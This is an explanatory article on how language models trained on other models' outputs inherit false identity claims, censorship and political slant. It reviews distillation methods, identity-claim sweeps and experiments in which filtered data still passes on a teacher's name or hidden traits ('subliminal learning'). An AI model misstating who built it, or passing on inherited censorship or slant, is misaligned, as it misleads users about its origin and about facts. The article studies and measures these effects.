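# Censorship, false identity and political slant in language models trained on other developers' models

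## What a model can pick up when it is trained on another model's answers

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek train these models to work as assistants. Many developers now train a new model partly on the answers of an older one, often another company's, because good answers are expensive to write by hand and an existing model can produce hundreds of thousands of them. The new model gets better at mathematics, code or conversation, but sometimes it also picks up unintended traits. For example, it may name Anthropic as its maker when Anthropic had no part in it (a false identity claim), or refuse questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre that models from other countries answer normally (local censorship). Some models refuse no questions but consistently favour one government's account of events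 (slant).

In distillation, developers train one model, the student, on the answers of an older model, the teacher. The base is the student as it was before distillation. When teacher and student share a trait, the student often got it from somewhere other than the teacher, because of how developers build these models.

### Tokens, weights and the stages of training

A model handles text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The model stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside the network. Training adjusts the weights to bring the predictions closer to some target.

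Developers train language models in stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes pretraining as running billions or trillions of examples through the model over weeks or months. This produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but has not been trained as an assistant. Post-training turns it into an assistant through supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts the weights using prompts paired with desired responses, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Developers normally set the assistant's name, tone and refusals during post-training, though the model already has some tendencies from pretraining.

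The system prompt and any filter that a company adds to its chat service can mislead a tester, because both can change answers from outside the model's weights. A system prompt is a standing instruction that the operator places before the user's message, and it often includes the assistant's name. A model may give the right name with a system prompt and the wrong one without it, so Zhong (2026), in *Model self-identification could be subliminally transferred*, removed all system prompts before asking models who made them. Researchers can avoid both the prompt and the filter when a model has open weights, which anyone may download. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, report that the censorship in DeepSeek's R1 model persists when people run it privately, so the company's website cannot be the only cause.

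### Three forms of distillation

The simplest form of this training uses only the teacher's written answers. A developer collects prompts, has the teacher answer them, discards the answers that fail some check, and fine-tunes the student on the rest. For an answer with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training lowers the sum of −log q(yₙ), where q(yₙ) is the probability the student gives to the teacher's nth token, given everything before it. The sum is small when the student would have written much the same answer. Because the method needs only text, it works on a closed model available only through a paid interface.

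A written answer leaves out most of what the teacher computed. Suppose that after the words "I was made by" a teacher gives 70% to "OpenAI", 20% to "a" and 5% to "Anthropic" (the numbers are invented). The text contains only one of these words, whereas distillation on next-token probabilities uses all of them and trains the student to match the teacher's whole distribution. The usual measure of the difference between the two distributions is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over every token v in the vocabulary of p(v) · log [p(v)/q(v)], where p is the teacher's distribution and q is the student's. It is zero only when the two agree on every token. This method provides far more information at each position than text does, but the developer needs access to the teacher's probabilities, and the two models' vocabularies have to match. Where they did not, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in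 *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, computed the loss only over the tokens on which both models' vocabularies agreed. Some developers save storage by keeping only the teacher's few most likely tokens at each position.

In on-policy distillation the student writes the text and the teacher scores it. The procedure of Tang and colleagues is typical:

1. The student receives the first 64 tokens of a document and writes a continuation.
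2. The teacher, whose weights stay fixed, computes its own next-token probabilities at every position of that continuation.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's at those positions, and the cycle starts again with new text.

In the experiments of *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026), this form differs from the previous one only in which model writes the training text, and the loss compares the same two distributions in both. Song and Zheng (2026) explain the reason for the change in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*. A student trained on fixed demonstrations later meets situations the demonstrations never covered, including the ones its own mistakes create.

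*How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* (2026) traces distillation on probabilities to 2015, distillation on generated text to 2016, and the on-policy version for language models to 2024. The on-policy version has spread fast, and *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) calls it a core technique of post-training. The same paper recommends training the student on teacher-written answers first when the two models reason too differently, so a single student may go through more than one form of distillation.

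The form of the training data affects how easily an auditor can check it. An auditor can search a file of written answers for refusals or company names. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher's influence comes through the probabilities attached to it, so a text search can miss that influence.

### A different base, or the same weights

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes how the company trained R1 from its own pretrained base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and then distilled it into six smaller models. None of the six started from a DeepSeek model. Four started from models in the Qwen2.5 series, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, with 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The other two, with 8 and 70 billion, started from models in the Llama series, made by the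 American company Meta. Meta had already trained the largest model's base, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, as an assistant. The other five bases were pretrained base models.

The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (*Nature*, 2025) breaks down the training data. The 804,745 samples include 395,285 in mathematics, 211,129 in code, about 20,500 in science and logic, and 177,812 general ones. The non-reasoning samples include creative writing, factual questions, translation and what DeepSeek calls "self-cognition", which presumably means questions about the assistant itself. DeepSeek trained the six student models on this set by supervised fine-tuning, in two or three passes, with no reinforcement learning afterwards.

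DeepSeek describes the samples as generated with R1, but an intermediate version of R1 wrote the reasoning samples, and much of the rest is fine-tuning data reused from an earlier assistant, DeepSeek-V3. After this data was complete, R1 went through one more stage of reinforcement learning, aimed partly at harmlessness. Any habit of refusal that R1 picked up only in that stage could not have reached the six student models through these samples.

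Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) says that the software company instead built its coding model Composer 2 from the weights of Kimi K2.5, a model with 1.04 trillion parameters from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Cursor first continued pretraining on a mix of mostly code, ending with a short round of fine-tuning, and then used large-scale reinforcement learning on coding tasks. Moonshot confirmed this in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, and described the arrangement as an authorised commercial partnership. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* (2026), Cursor trained the successor, Composer 2.5, from the same weights in the same way.

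A Llama model trained on R1's answers starts with none of DeepSeek's weights, so anything it picks up from R1 must come through the training samples. Cursor's Composer 2 started from the weights of Kimi K2.5, so it had any trait in those weights from the beginning, whether or not Cursor's data included Kimi's answers. For Composer 2, the question is how much of any such trait survived the later training. Press and politicians tend to treat both cases as American products "built on" Chinese models. Semafor's July 2026 report on distillation from DeepSeek, for example, also mentioned the criticism Cursor had drawn for using Kimi.

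### Four routes to the same trait

The most obvious way for a model to pick up a trait is from examples in its training data. Naseh and colleagues found that R1's censored answers skip the reasoning and go straight to either a refusal or a stock passage praising China's position. If the training set includes a few hundred such answers, the student model learns them in the same way it learns everything else in the set. The set will include them only if some of the prompts touched on the subject. A collection of mathematics problems will contain hardly any answers about Taiwan, even if the teacher model is heavily censored, and a developer who finds some can delete them.

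A student model can also learn another assistant's name through its writing style. Pretraining data from the web contains a great deal of chatbot output, some of it next to the chatbot's name, so the student may connect a style with a particular assistant before distillation begins. Fine-tuning on everyday answers from Anthropic's Claude then teaches the student Claude's style and, with it, the name. Zhong observed this with answers from which a filter had removed every mention of models and companies. The student may pick up more than style, however. In *Models inherit the writer not who the writer was imitating* (2026), students trained on one model's imitation of another took on the imitated style, but their identity claims leaned towards the model that had written the text.

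A model can also pick up traits through statistical signals that have no visible meaning, so a person reading the data would find nothing to delete. Tang and colleagues passed a teacher model's preference for a particular animal to student models through lists of numbers, an effect researchers call subliminal learning.

Finally, the trait may have a source other than the teacher. The student's base model may already have had it, or it may come from contamination, which is text by or about other AI models that enters the training data from the web without anyone choosing it. DeepSeek says in its supplement that it pretrained DeepSeek-V3-Base only on ordinary web pages and e-books, but that some of those pages contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models. Those answers would be enough to explain a DeepSeek model calling itself ChatGPT, even if DeepSeek did no distillation,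 but they would not rule distillation out.

### How much did the student inherit?

Separating the last route from the others takes at least three measurements. Let T, S and B be the rates at which teacher, student and base show the trait on the same questions, under the same conditions. The inherited share is

(S − B) / (T − B)

The numerator is the change that came with distillation, and the denominator is the largest change that imitation could have produced. A share of 0 means the student stayed at its base model's rate, a share of 1 means it reached the teacher's rate, and a negative share means it moved away from the teacher's rate.

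Here is an example in which every number is invented. A teacher refuses 80% of a set of questions about Chinese politics. Its student refuses 62%. Anyone who tests only these two models will conclude that about three quarters of the censorship came through. But the developer had chosen a base that was itself censored, and that base refused 62% of the questions before distillation began. The share is (62 − 62) / (80 − 62), which is zero. The student is censored and inherited none of it. With other bases, the same student would have a different history:

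| Base (all figures invented) | T | B | S | Inherited share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already as censored as the student | 80% | 62% | 62% | 0 |
| Almost uncensored | 80% | 2% | 62% | 0.77 |
| More censored than the student | 80% | 70% | 62% | −0.8 |

In the bottom row, distillation made the student less censored, even though the teacher refused more often than any other model. This could happen if most of the training data were mathematics and code, and training on it weakened the censorship the student already had.

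This is a practical problem in the R1 family. Four of the six students have Qwen bases, and Naseh and colleagues mention that people had seen similar censorship in Qwen's web chatbot. Refusals in those four could come from either R1 or the Qwen base, so the two Llama students are a cleaner test. The formula can't be used for Composer 2 because Kimi K2.5 is both the supposed teacher and the base, so T equals B and the denominator is zero.

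Even a correct B is not always enough to isolate the teacher's contribution, because fine-tuning on anything can shift a trait. Zhong tested OLMo-3-32B, an open pretrained base model, and found that it claimed to be a GPT model in 25.6% of answers before any fine-tuning. The rate rose to 45.5% after fine-tuning on human-written answers, and to 70.5% after fine-tuning on answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o instead. If we assume that GPT-4o itself always claims to be a GPT model, the inherited share is 0.60 measured from the untouched base, but 0.46 measured from the model fine-tuned on human answers, which serves as the control. The second figure is the better estimate of what GPT-4o contributed, since 20 of the 45 points of increase appeared without any GPT-4o text. Both figures are rough because the experiment had one training run per condition and 22 questions, each asked eight times.

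The share also becomes erratic when the teacher's and base's rates are close. With a teacher at 50% and a base at 45%, on 100 questions each, the sampling error on either rate is about as large as the gap between them, so the share could take almost any value. It is safer to publish the three rates next to the share.

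## Models that say they are another company's assistant

A false identity claim has to name another developer's model, so a wrong version number alone doesn't count. For example, GPT-4 doesn't make a false identity claim when it calls itself GPT-3.5, because OpenAI built both models.

Developers were already trying to prevent such claims in 2023. In March of that year LMSYS, the Large Model Systems Organization, released Vicuna, a chatbot it had built by fine-tuning Meta's Llama on conversations that ChatGPT users had shared on the website ShareGPT. According to the documentation for *FastChat*, the software behind Vicuna, LMSYS used about 125,000 conversations and filtered out "inappropriate or low-quality samples". FastChat's cleaning script searches both user and assistant messages for "openai" and "chatgpt", and drops the whole conversation if either word appears. In the example data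 that comes with the software, a user asks "Who are you?" and the assistant answers that it is Vicuna and that LMSYS researchers trained it.

The filter removed harmless conversations about OpenAI's products and kept any that mentioned only "GPT-4". It also left ChatGPT's writing style unchanged, which matters for how names pass from one model to another.

Other assistants of the period used OpenAI's name in public. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) describes the case of Spark, an assistant from the Chinese speech-recognition company iFlytek. Spark appeared to tell a user that OpenAI had developed it, and when asked for details of its API, it gave a link to OpenAI's. People suspected iFlytek of selling ChatGPT under a new name. The company denied this and blamed training datasets that many developers share.

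### When the wrong name is not the model's own claim

A model can give the wrong name for reasons unrelated to what it learned in training. The simplest is a system prompt that assigns the name. In July 2026, researchers added one line, such as "You are Claude", to the system prompts of seven models. They tested 38 pairings of a model with another model's name, and in 29 of them the model used the assigned name in at least 90% of its answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 called itself Kimi in all ten answers.

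Even if testers leave the system prompt empty, the company hosting the model may add one without telling them. They can check by sending only the word "hi" and looking at how many tokens the host reports for the request. The count should be no more than about ten, including the markers that separate speakers' turns. If it is much higher, the host has probably added hidden text.

A reseller can also serve a different model from the one it advertises, in which case a name that seems wrong may be correct. Customers sometimes switch models themselves. Moonshot, the developer of Kimi, offers an interface that accepts requests in Anthropic's format, so a user can run a tool designed for Claude on Kimi by changing one setting, according to China-US Focus' *The Identity Crisis* (2026). If the tool then displays the name Claude, the name may come from the tool's own instructions.

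The best way to check whether a dishonest reseller is causing the wrong names is to ask the same model through its developer's own service. Researchers did this for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which both sometimes say they are another company's assistant. The rates were about the same directly from Anthropic, through the reseller OpenRouter and on Amazon's cloud service, so a dishonest reseller can't be the explanation. Opus 4.8 gave wrong names significantly more often on Google's cloud service, so even an honest host can apparently affect the rate, though nobody has explained why.

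Finally, a user can lead the model into agreeing. Li and colleagues include an exchange with Bard, Google's early chatbot, in which a user asked in Chinese whether Baidu had developed it. Bard said yes, denied that Google had, and still named Baidu when the user repeated the question in English. The answers after the first "yes" are weak evidence, because a model predicts each answer from the text before it, and that text now included the claim.

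In a 2026 test of 190 models, researchers asked "Are you X?" in English and Chinese for ten real assistants, leaving out the model's own family, and for three invented ones named Meridian-4, Solace and Cobalt. A yes to an invented name shows only a readiness to agree, so those answers give a baseline for the real names. More models answered yes to Qwen than to any other name, followed by Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek, while almost none answered yes to Mistral or Llama. The ranking was different when researchers asked the same models an open question, and most of the wrong names they gave were ChatGPT or Claude. Yes answers to "Are you Qwen?" should therefore be counted separately from unprompted claims to be Qwen.

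### A first count in 2024

Li and colleagues were the first to study the problem systematically. They collected identity questions from the internet and had a language model write variations, for a total of 77 questions. They questioned models from English-speaking countries in Chinese and Chinese models in English. A language model then sorted the answers into six types of confusion. Of 27 models, seven (25.93%) gave at least one confused answer.

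That figure covers more than false identity claims, because the six types include some milder faults, such as claiming abilities the model lacks or describing itself too vaguely. Testing of a model also stopped at its first confused answer, so the figure doesn't distinguish a model that gives a confused answer to one question in 77 from one that does so every time.

In 63% of the confused answers, the model named the wrong creator. Plain statements such as "I am ChatGPT", which had caused the earlier embarrassments, had almost disappeared. Li and colleagues suspect that developers had trained their models on the exact questions that had prompted them. Spark fits this explanation, since by 2024 it answered every identity question with the same stock paragraph about being iFlytek Spark and made no errors on the test.

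Li and colleagues also tested whether a confused model is simply the other model under a new label, as had been suspected of Spark. They gave the models the same questions and compared how often each used the various parts of speech. Versions of the same model were nearly alike, but the confused models differed clearly from one another and from the models they named. Li and colleagues conclude that the false names are hallucinations. The results are evidence against relabelling, but much weaker evidence against distillation, because a student model can learn from a teacher model's answers and still write differently.

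In a survey of 208 people by Li and colleagues, 49% said a model's false identity would make them disappointed in its developer, and 30% thought the likely cause was plagiarism.

### The sweep of 190 models

The 2026 test of 190 models is much larger. The researchers started with 238 models on OpenRouter, which passes requests on to the companies that host each model. They used token counts to look for hidden system prompts and kept the 180 models that had at least one host with no sign of a hidden prompt. They ran ten more open-weight models themselves. For each OpenRouter model, they chose one host and turned off automatic switching so that all the model's answers came from that host.

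The main part consisted of eight short questions, such as "Who are you?" and "Introduce yourself", in English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, French, Spanish and Vietnamese. The researchers asked each question five times in each language, without a system prompt and with some randomness in the choice of tokens. This produced 320 answers per model and about 60,000 in total. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, extracted the name and creator from each answer. The researchers counted a mismatch whenever the claimed identity differed from the official name of the model's family. This rule would also count a Google model that gave the name of another Google product, so the category is slightly wider than false identity claims.

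About 60% of the models gave a wrong name at least once. Across all models, about 8% of answers were wrong, but the median model was wrong in less than 1% of its answers.

These figures are consistent with one another. Over 320 answers, even a rare slip will probably show up. If a model gives a wrong name in 0.3% of its answers, and each answer is independent of the others, the chance of at least one wrong name is 1 − 0.997³²⁰, or about 62%. The average is far from the median because a minority of models are wrong very often. Half of the models were wrong in fewer than about three answers each, so together they account for at most 300 or so of the nearly 5,000 wrong answers, and the other half produced the rest. The "60% of models" figure therefore mostly reflects rare slips, and far fewer models often give a wrong name.

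How often models claimed to be another company's assistant depended heavily on the language of the question. Across all models, the rate was lowest in English and highest in Japanese. Claude Opus 4.8 made the false claim only in Chinese, while Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models had high rates in Korean, Russian and Spanish but never made it in Chinese. A developer that tests only in English, or only in its home language, can easily miss the problem.

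### Why it matters which wrong name a model gives

Suppose two hypothetical models each give a wrong name in 100 of their 320 answers. The first says "Claude" 97 times, while the second uses a dozen names, none more than 40 times. Their error rates are identical, but the first has learned a particular false answer, whereas the second seems to have learned no answer and produces whichever assistant's name is likely at the moment.

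The sweep found both models that consistently gave one wrong name and models that gave many. When Moonshot's Kimi K2, K2-0905 and K2.5 misnamed themselves, they gave the name Claude in about 95–100% of cases. The instruction-trained versions of OLMo gave the name ChatGPT just as consistently. Perceptron Mk1 gave a wrong name in 88% of its answers, far more than most models, but those answers included more than a dozen identities, and the most common accounted for less than half of them.

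The inherited share from the previous section should therefore be calculated from the teacher, student and base rates for one specific claim, such as "I am Claude". A general rise in wrong names would not be evidence of learning from Claude in particular. Consistency in the wrong name also means little without a reasonable number of errors, since a model with three wrong answers can easily give the same name all three times. Consistency doesn't identify a teacher on its own either, because the OLMo-3 base that Zhong tested already leaned towards GPT before any fine-tuning.

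### The earlier sweep of 102 models

In a smaller sweep earlier in 2026, 38 of 102 models on OpenRouter claimed at least once to be a different model. The researchers had excluded another 25, including Grok 4, because every available host added a hidden system prompt. They used 32 prompts in English and Chinese. Some asked for a name, some were only greetings such as "hi", and one asked the model whether its developer was telling the truth about what it was. Software searched for the names of other models and companies in the answers and in the reasoning that some models write out before answering.

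| | Li and colleagues | Sweep of 102 models | Sweep of 190 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 77, stopping at the first confused answer | 32 | 8, each in every language |
| Languages | English or Chinese | English and Chinese | Eight |
| Answers per model | Varies | 56 | 320 |
| Models with at least one wrong answer | 26% | 37% | About 60% |

The bottom row does not establish a trend, because the three studies could have produced these percentages even if models had not changed. The model from the earlier example, wrong in 0.3% of its answers, has a 62% chance of being caught in 320 answers but only about a 15% chance in 56. The largest sweep also added six languages, and models are wrong least often in English, which made up much of the smaller sweep.

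In the sweep of 102 models, DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale had the highest rate, at 77%, followed by Kimi K2.5 at 39%, Step 3.5 Flash at 27%, Mercury 2 at 23% and DeepSeek V3 at 16%. Kimi K2.5 would introduce itself as Claude in reply to "hi", so a leading question was not needed to prompt the claim.

### DeepSeek, Claude, GLM and Kimi K3

DeepSeek V3 made the problem widely known. Soon after its release in December 2024, users noticed that it said it was ChatGPT, based on GPT-4, when asked "What model are you?" The AI researcher Lucas Beyer repeated the test on 27 December and got ChatGPT in five of eight answers and DeepSeek V3 in the other three, as quoted in Neowin's *DeepSeek V3 has a problem it keeps claiming to be ChatGPT*. His test shows that the behaviour could be reproduced, but eight answers are too few to estimate a rate precisely, with a 95% confidence interval of about 31% to 86%. The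 16% in the sweep of 102 is well below that range. The difference could come from the questions, since a greeting is less likely than a direct question to make a model state its name.

Claude also misidentifies itself, usually in Chinese. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered one Chinese question by saying it was ChatGPT and another by saying it was DeepSeek. In the sweep of 190, an Anthropic model asked in Chinese which company developed it replied that it was Qwen, from Alibaba Cloud. Another answer, in Russian, named DeepSeek-V3. One of OpenAI's models claimed in Chinese that Anthropic had developed it, and one of Google's introduced itself in Japanese as GPT-4o. American models also give the names of Chinese models and of each other, which complicates the use of false names as proof of copying.

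The evidence that GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, calls itself Claude is so far limited to user reports, which the small controlled test of seven models in July 2026 did not reproduce. Asked directly without a system prompt, GLM 5.2 gave its own name in all ten answers, though that result is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 28%. Asked indirectly who had created it, it named OpenAI in two of 14 answers and never Anthropic. The users may also have been talking to GLM through software with a system prompt written for Claude, or have seen the claim only late in a long conversation.

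Kimi K3 did claim to be Claude under controlled conditions. On 17 July 2026 the same researchers asked it directly who it was, with an empty system prompt, and it answered Kimi six times and Claude four times. None of the other six models gave another assistant's name. Instructions made little difference to K3. When the system prompt told it that it was Claude, it gave that name in only five of ten answers, and when the prompt told it that it was Kimi, it still answered Claude once. Ryan Greenblatt, who tested K3 at about the same time, found that most of its Claude claims came from one wording of the question. His comparison models, from the Qwen and GPT families, made none in 48 answers each.

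Three days later, on 20 July, the researchers asked K3 the direct question again through the same Moonshot service, and it answered Kimi all ten times. It did not claim to be Claude in any of 40 answers across four versions of the test. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because a model that still said Claude 40% of the time would avoid it ten times in a row only about 0.6% of the time. The researchers suspect that Moonshot changed something in the way it served the model. It could have added a hidden instruction, filtered the answers or replaced the weights, and these changes would look much the same from outside the service.

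## How a name passes through data that does not contain it

A developer who doesn't want a new model to call itself Claude can search the training data for "Claude" and "Anthropic" and delete every answer that contains either word. LMSYS filtered Vicuna's data this way in 2023 for OpenAI's names. But in July 2026 Zhong trained a model on data without any such names, and it then claimed to be Claude in more than half of its answers to questions about its identity. The model had already learned the word in pretraining, so fine-tuning only had to connect it with the model's own answers.

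### A thousand everyday answers

Zhong began with No Robots, a public dataset of everyday requests and answers written by people. Zhong removed requests that came with a system message and the category of chatbot role-play, where a user might have given the assistant a name. Six models then answered the remaining requests: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and DeepSeek-V3. The original human answers served as the control. A filter searched requests and answers for anything about AI or the assistant's identity and dropped about 1.2% of the rows, mostly because of the request, so the models had evidently said very little about themselves. Zhong kept 1,000 rows from each set.

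The training used low-rank adaptation, which freezes the model's original weights and trains a small number of extra ones. One pass through the data takes only 16 updates of 64 answers each. Zhong then asked each student 22 identity questions, eight times each, and used a small OpenAI model to sort each student's 176 answers by claimed identity.

OLMo-3-32B, the open base model from the earlier example, claimed to be Claude in 4.0% of answers before any fine-tuning and in 2.8% after fine-tuning on human answers. Fine-tuning on Claude Sonnet 4's answers instead brought the rate to 52.8%, and Claude Sonnet 5's brought it to 54.0%. After fine-tuning on GPT-4o's answers, OLMo-3 claimed to be GPT at a rate 25 percentage points higher than after fine-tuning on human answers. When asked "who do you work for lol", the model trained on human answers replied that nobody employed it. Seven of eight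 replies named OpenAI after training on GPT-4o's answers, and seven of eight named Anthropic after training on Sonnet 4's. Training on answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 or GPT-5.5 had little effect on how often OLMo-3 claimed to be the model that wrote them.

Training on the human answers had also raised the rate of GPT claims, partly because the model named some AI model more often (in 62.5% of answers, up from 50.0%) and partly because GPT's share of those answers grew from 51.1% to 72.7%. Learning to respond like an assistant was apparently enough to make the model name the best-known assistant more often. This doesn't complicate the Claude result, because training on the human answers slightly lowered the rate of Claude claims.

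Zhong ran each condition once, with a default learning rate, so small differences between conditions mean little. The 176 answers are also not independent. If a model tends to answer the same question the same way each time, the effective sample size is closer to 22. On that pessimistic assumption, the 25-point effect of GPT-4o's answers is less than two standard errors, and the 50-point effect of Sonnet 4's is more than four. These calculations leave out the variation between training runs.

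*Models inherit the writer not who the writer was imitating*, a partial replication with three students and three teachers, gives some idea of that variation. Claims to be the teacher rose by an average of 17.1 points over the human control, and results across the nine student-teacher pairs correlated with Zhong's at 0.83. But one base model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, claimed to be GPT 25 points less often after training on GPT-4o's answers, although in Zhong's experiment it did so more often. The paper does not explain the reversal.

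### From a style to a name

According to Zhong, the pretraining text includes some of Claude's answers next to its name, and a speaker with Claude's style in that text usually gives the name "Claude". Fine-tuning then makes the model write in this style whenever it responds to a user, so it becomes likely to answer "Claude" when someone asks who it is.

Claude's name passed to models from several unrelated developers, whereas subliminal learning, as Anthropic originally described it, depends on the teacher and student starting from the same weights.

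The explanation requires assistants to have recognisable styles, and there is good evidence that they do. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on answers from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek. It identified the source of 97.1% of new answers, where guessing would give 20%. Accuracy was still 88.9% when the words of each answer were shuffled, so much of the difference lies in vocabulary. For example, ChatGPT favoured "certainly" and "overall", while Claude favoured "according to" and "based on". The assistants also differ in what they say, since a classifier could still identify the source of more than 91% of answers after another model had paraphrased them or translated them into Chinese, and of 58.1% from one-paragraph summaries.

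Student models pick up these habits. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of a Qwen base model on answers from Llama and another on answers from Google's Gemma. A classifier could tell the two copies apart 98.9% of the time.

These classifiers, however, learned from labelled examples. Zhong's explanation requires a model to connect a style with a name without being taught the pairing, and the evidence for that is more mixed. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026), five frontier models had to name the model that wrote a text without a list of candidates. The three strongest wrongly attributed almost every text by Kimi K3 to Claude, making the same connection that K3 did when it introduced itself as Claude.

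In other tests, the connection was crude. Most models in *Know Thyself?* (2025) tended to name GPT or Claude when asked who wrote a text, perhaps because they associate good writing with a few leading families. *Style, Not Self* (2026) tested attribution on computer code. For two pairs of models, every judge scored below chance because it could distinguish the two styles but swapped the names.

OLMo-3 readily took on the names GPT and Claude but not Gemini or DeepSeek, which is roughly the pattern that a crude connection favouring the first two would produce. The comparison is only suggestive, because naming the author of a text on request is a different task from answering "who are you?" after fine-tuning.

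### What the pretraining text contains

If the names come from pretraining, the effect should depend on a model's pretraining data. Zhong compared nine base models of different ages. Pythia's pretraining text dates from 2020, two years before ChatGPT, and Pythia was the only model whose claims to be GPT did not rise significantly after training on GPT-4o's answers. Training on Claude's answers produced a clear rise in claims to be Claude only from OLMo-3 onwards. Zhong saw a rise in claims to be Gemini only in Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5.

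This is the order in which one would expect the names to spread across the web. But newer models also differ from older ones in other ways. The age of the text is not the only influence, since OLMo-3-32B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B picked up names more readily than smaller models from the same families.

Zhong also searched several open pretraining corpora for the names. OLMo-3's corpus contains 62.8 million mentions of ChatGPT and 65,831 of DeepSeek, a ratio of nearly a thousand to one, which is consistent with DeepSeek's name failing to pass. The counts are rough because some mentions of "Claude" or "Gemini" concern paintings or galaxies, and early hits for "GPT-4" refer to an unrelated trading system. Even a genuine mention may not help a model connect a name with a style. A news report about ChatGPT, for example, contains little or none of ChatGPT's writing. The useful documents are like a page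 Zhong found in an older corpus, where someone asks about the merits of Anthropic's assistant and a long answer follows under the label "Claude".

The students' mistakes about versions are better evidence. Most students named an older, more widely discussed model from the same family instead of their actual teacher. For instance, after training on Claude Sonnet 4's answers, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B introduced itself as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude 4 came up only 13 times in Zhong's transcripts. Twelve of those were from this student, and they made up only about a tenth of its claims to be Claude. If a model picked up a name from web text, the name should be out of date in this way, because people had had longer to write about the older version.

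Zhong gives the same explanation for why GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 generally passed on their names less than GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 did. The newer models' styles may have moved away from the older ChatGPT and Claude answers that dominate the pretraining text. But Zhong did not measure that change, and OLMo-3-32B is an exception, since Sonnet 5's answers worked as well on it as Sonnet 4's. The evidence for the link to the pretraining text is only correlational. A direct test would be to pretrain the same model twice, once without any documents that show an assistant's answers next to its name, and then fine-tune both versions on Claude's answers.

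### Changing the style and keeping the content

Zhong tested directly whether the style of the fine-tuning data matters. GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrote Claude Sonnet 4's answers in "caveman" English and removed the formatting. A list of territories became sentences such as "Brazil have many cities." Zhong then took the three instruction-tuned models that had responded most strongly to the original answers and trained them on the rewritten answers. The effect nearly disappeared in two of them. In the third, DeepSeek-V3.1, it fell from 66 points to 28, so the substance of the answers apparently mattered too for that model.

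The rewriting changed the author as well as the style, because every word now came from an OpenAI model, and it probably removed any other trace that Claude leaves in its text. *Models inherit the writer not who the writer was imitating* separated author from style by having one model imitate another. For example, Gemini answered the 1,000 requests in Claude's style. Some instructions named the model to imitate, while others only showed three anonymous examples of its answers. If style alone determined the name, students trained on these imitations should have claimed the imitated identity more often.

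Over 36 training runs, the students' writing moved an average of 10.6 points towards the imitated model, as measured by a classifier, but their claims to be that model rose by only 0.3 points (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 2.2). Claims to be the model that had actually written the answers stayed 17.7 points above the human control. The strongest imitation, Gemini copying GPT from examples, shifted the students' writing by 30.5 points, with three training runs per student. Their claims to be GPT fell by 2.5 points, a change within the margin of error.

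Students whose writing moved further towards the imitated style did not claim the imitated name more often, so the features that prompt the name seem to be partly different from the ones a classifier uses to recognise a style. Those features are still unknown. The imitations were incomplete, since in 35 of the 36 cases the classifier still attributed the student's writing more to the real author than to any other model, and a student that writes mostly like Gemini and somewhat like Claude may still count as Gemini. But if style explained the name, a larger shift in style should have made the imitated name at least slightly more common. The name must have come from earlier training, because the filtered answers again contained no names.

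DeepSeek-V3.1 was again the exception. After it trained on Gemini's imitations of Claude, its claims about its identity shifted from Gemini towards Claude by 28 points when Gemini's instructions had named Claude, and by 16 points when Gemini had worked from examples. Yet the imitations made from examples changed its writing more. Gemini may have reproduced something about how Claude handles requests that affects DeepSeek-V3.1 but that a measure of writing style largely misses.

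### Many characters in one model

Zhong connects these results to a broader idea about what assistants are, set out in *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026). Web text has many authors, and to predict how a speech by Barack Obama continues or what a character in a novel will do next, a model has to represent that person or character. On this view, pretraining produces something like an author with a large cast of characters, including real people, fictional ones and earlier AI systems. Post-training then selects one character, the Assistant, and refines it. Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, credit earlier writers with the general idea.

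The formal statement in *The Persona Selection Model* treats training examples as evidence about who is speaking. After pretraining, the model has a probability distribution over possible characters. Training it to give answer y to request x raises the weight of characters who would have answered that way and lowers the weight of the others. The result is still a distribution, so the context of a conversation can bring out a different character. In symbols, this is Bayes' rule:

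P(speaker | answers) ∝ P(answers | speaker) × P(speaker)

OLMo-3's figures show how this would work. Before fine-tuning, 25.6% of its answers identified it as GPT and 4.0% as Claude, which gives starting odds of about 6 to 1 in favour of GPT. Suppose that each of Sonnet 4's answers is twice as likely to come from Claude as from GPT (an invented figure). After three answers the odds are 5 to 4 in favour of Claude, and after ten they are 160 to 1. A thousand answers would make Claude almost certain, but the fine-tuned OLMo-3 identified itself as Claude only about half the time. Fine-tuning moved it in the direction the rule predicts, but by much less. Marks and colleagues themselves consider it too strong to say that fine-tuning is only this kind of updating.

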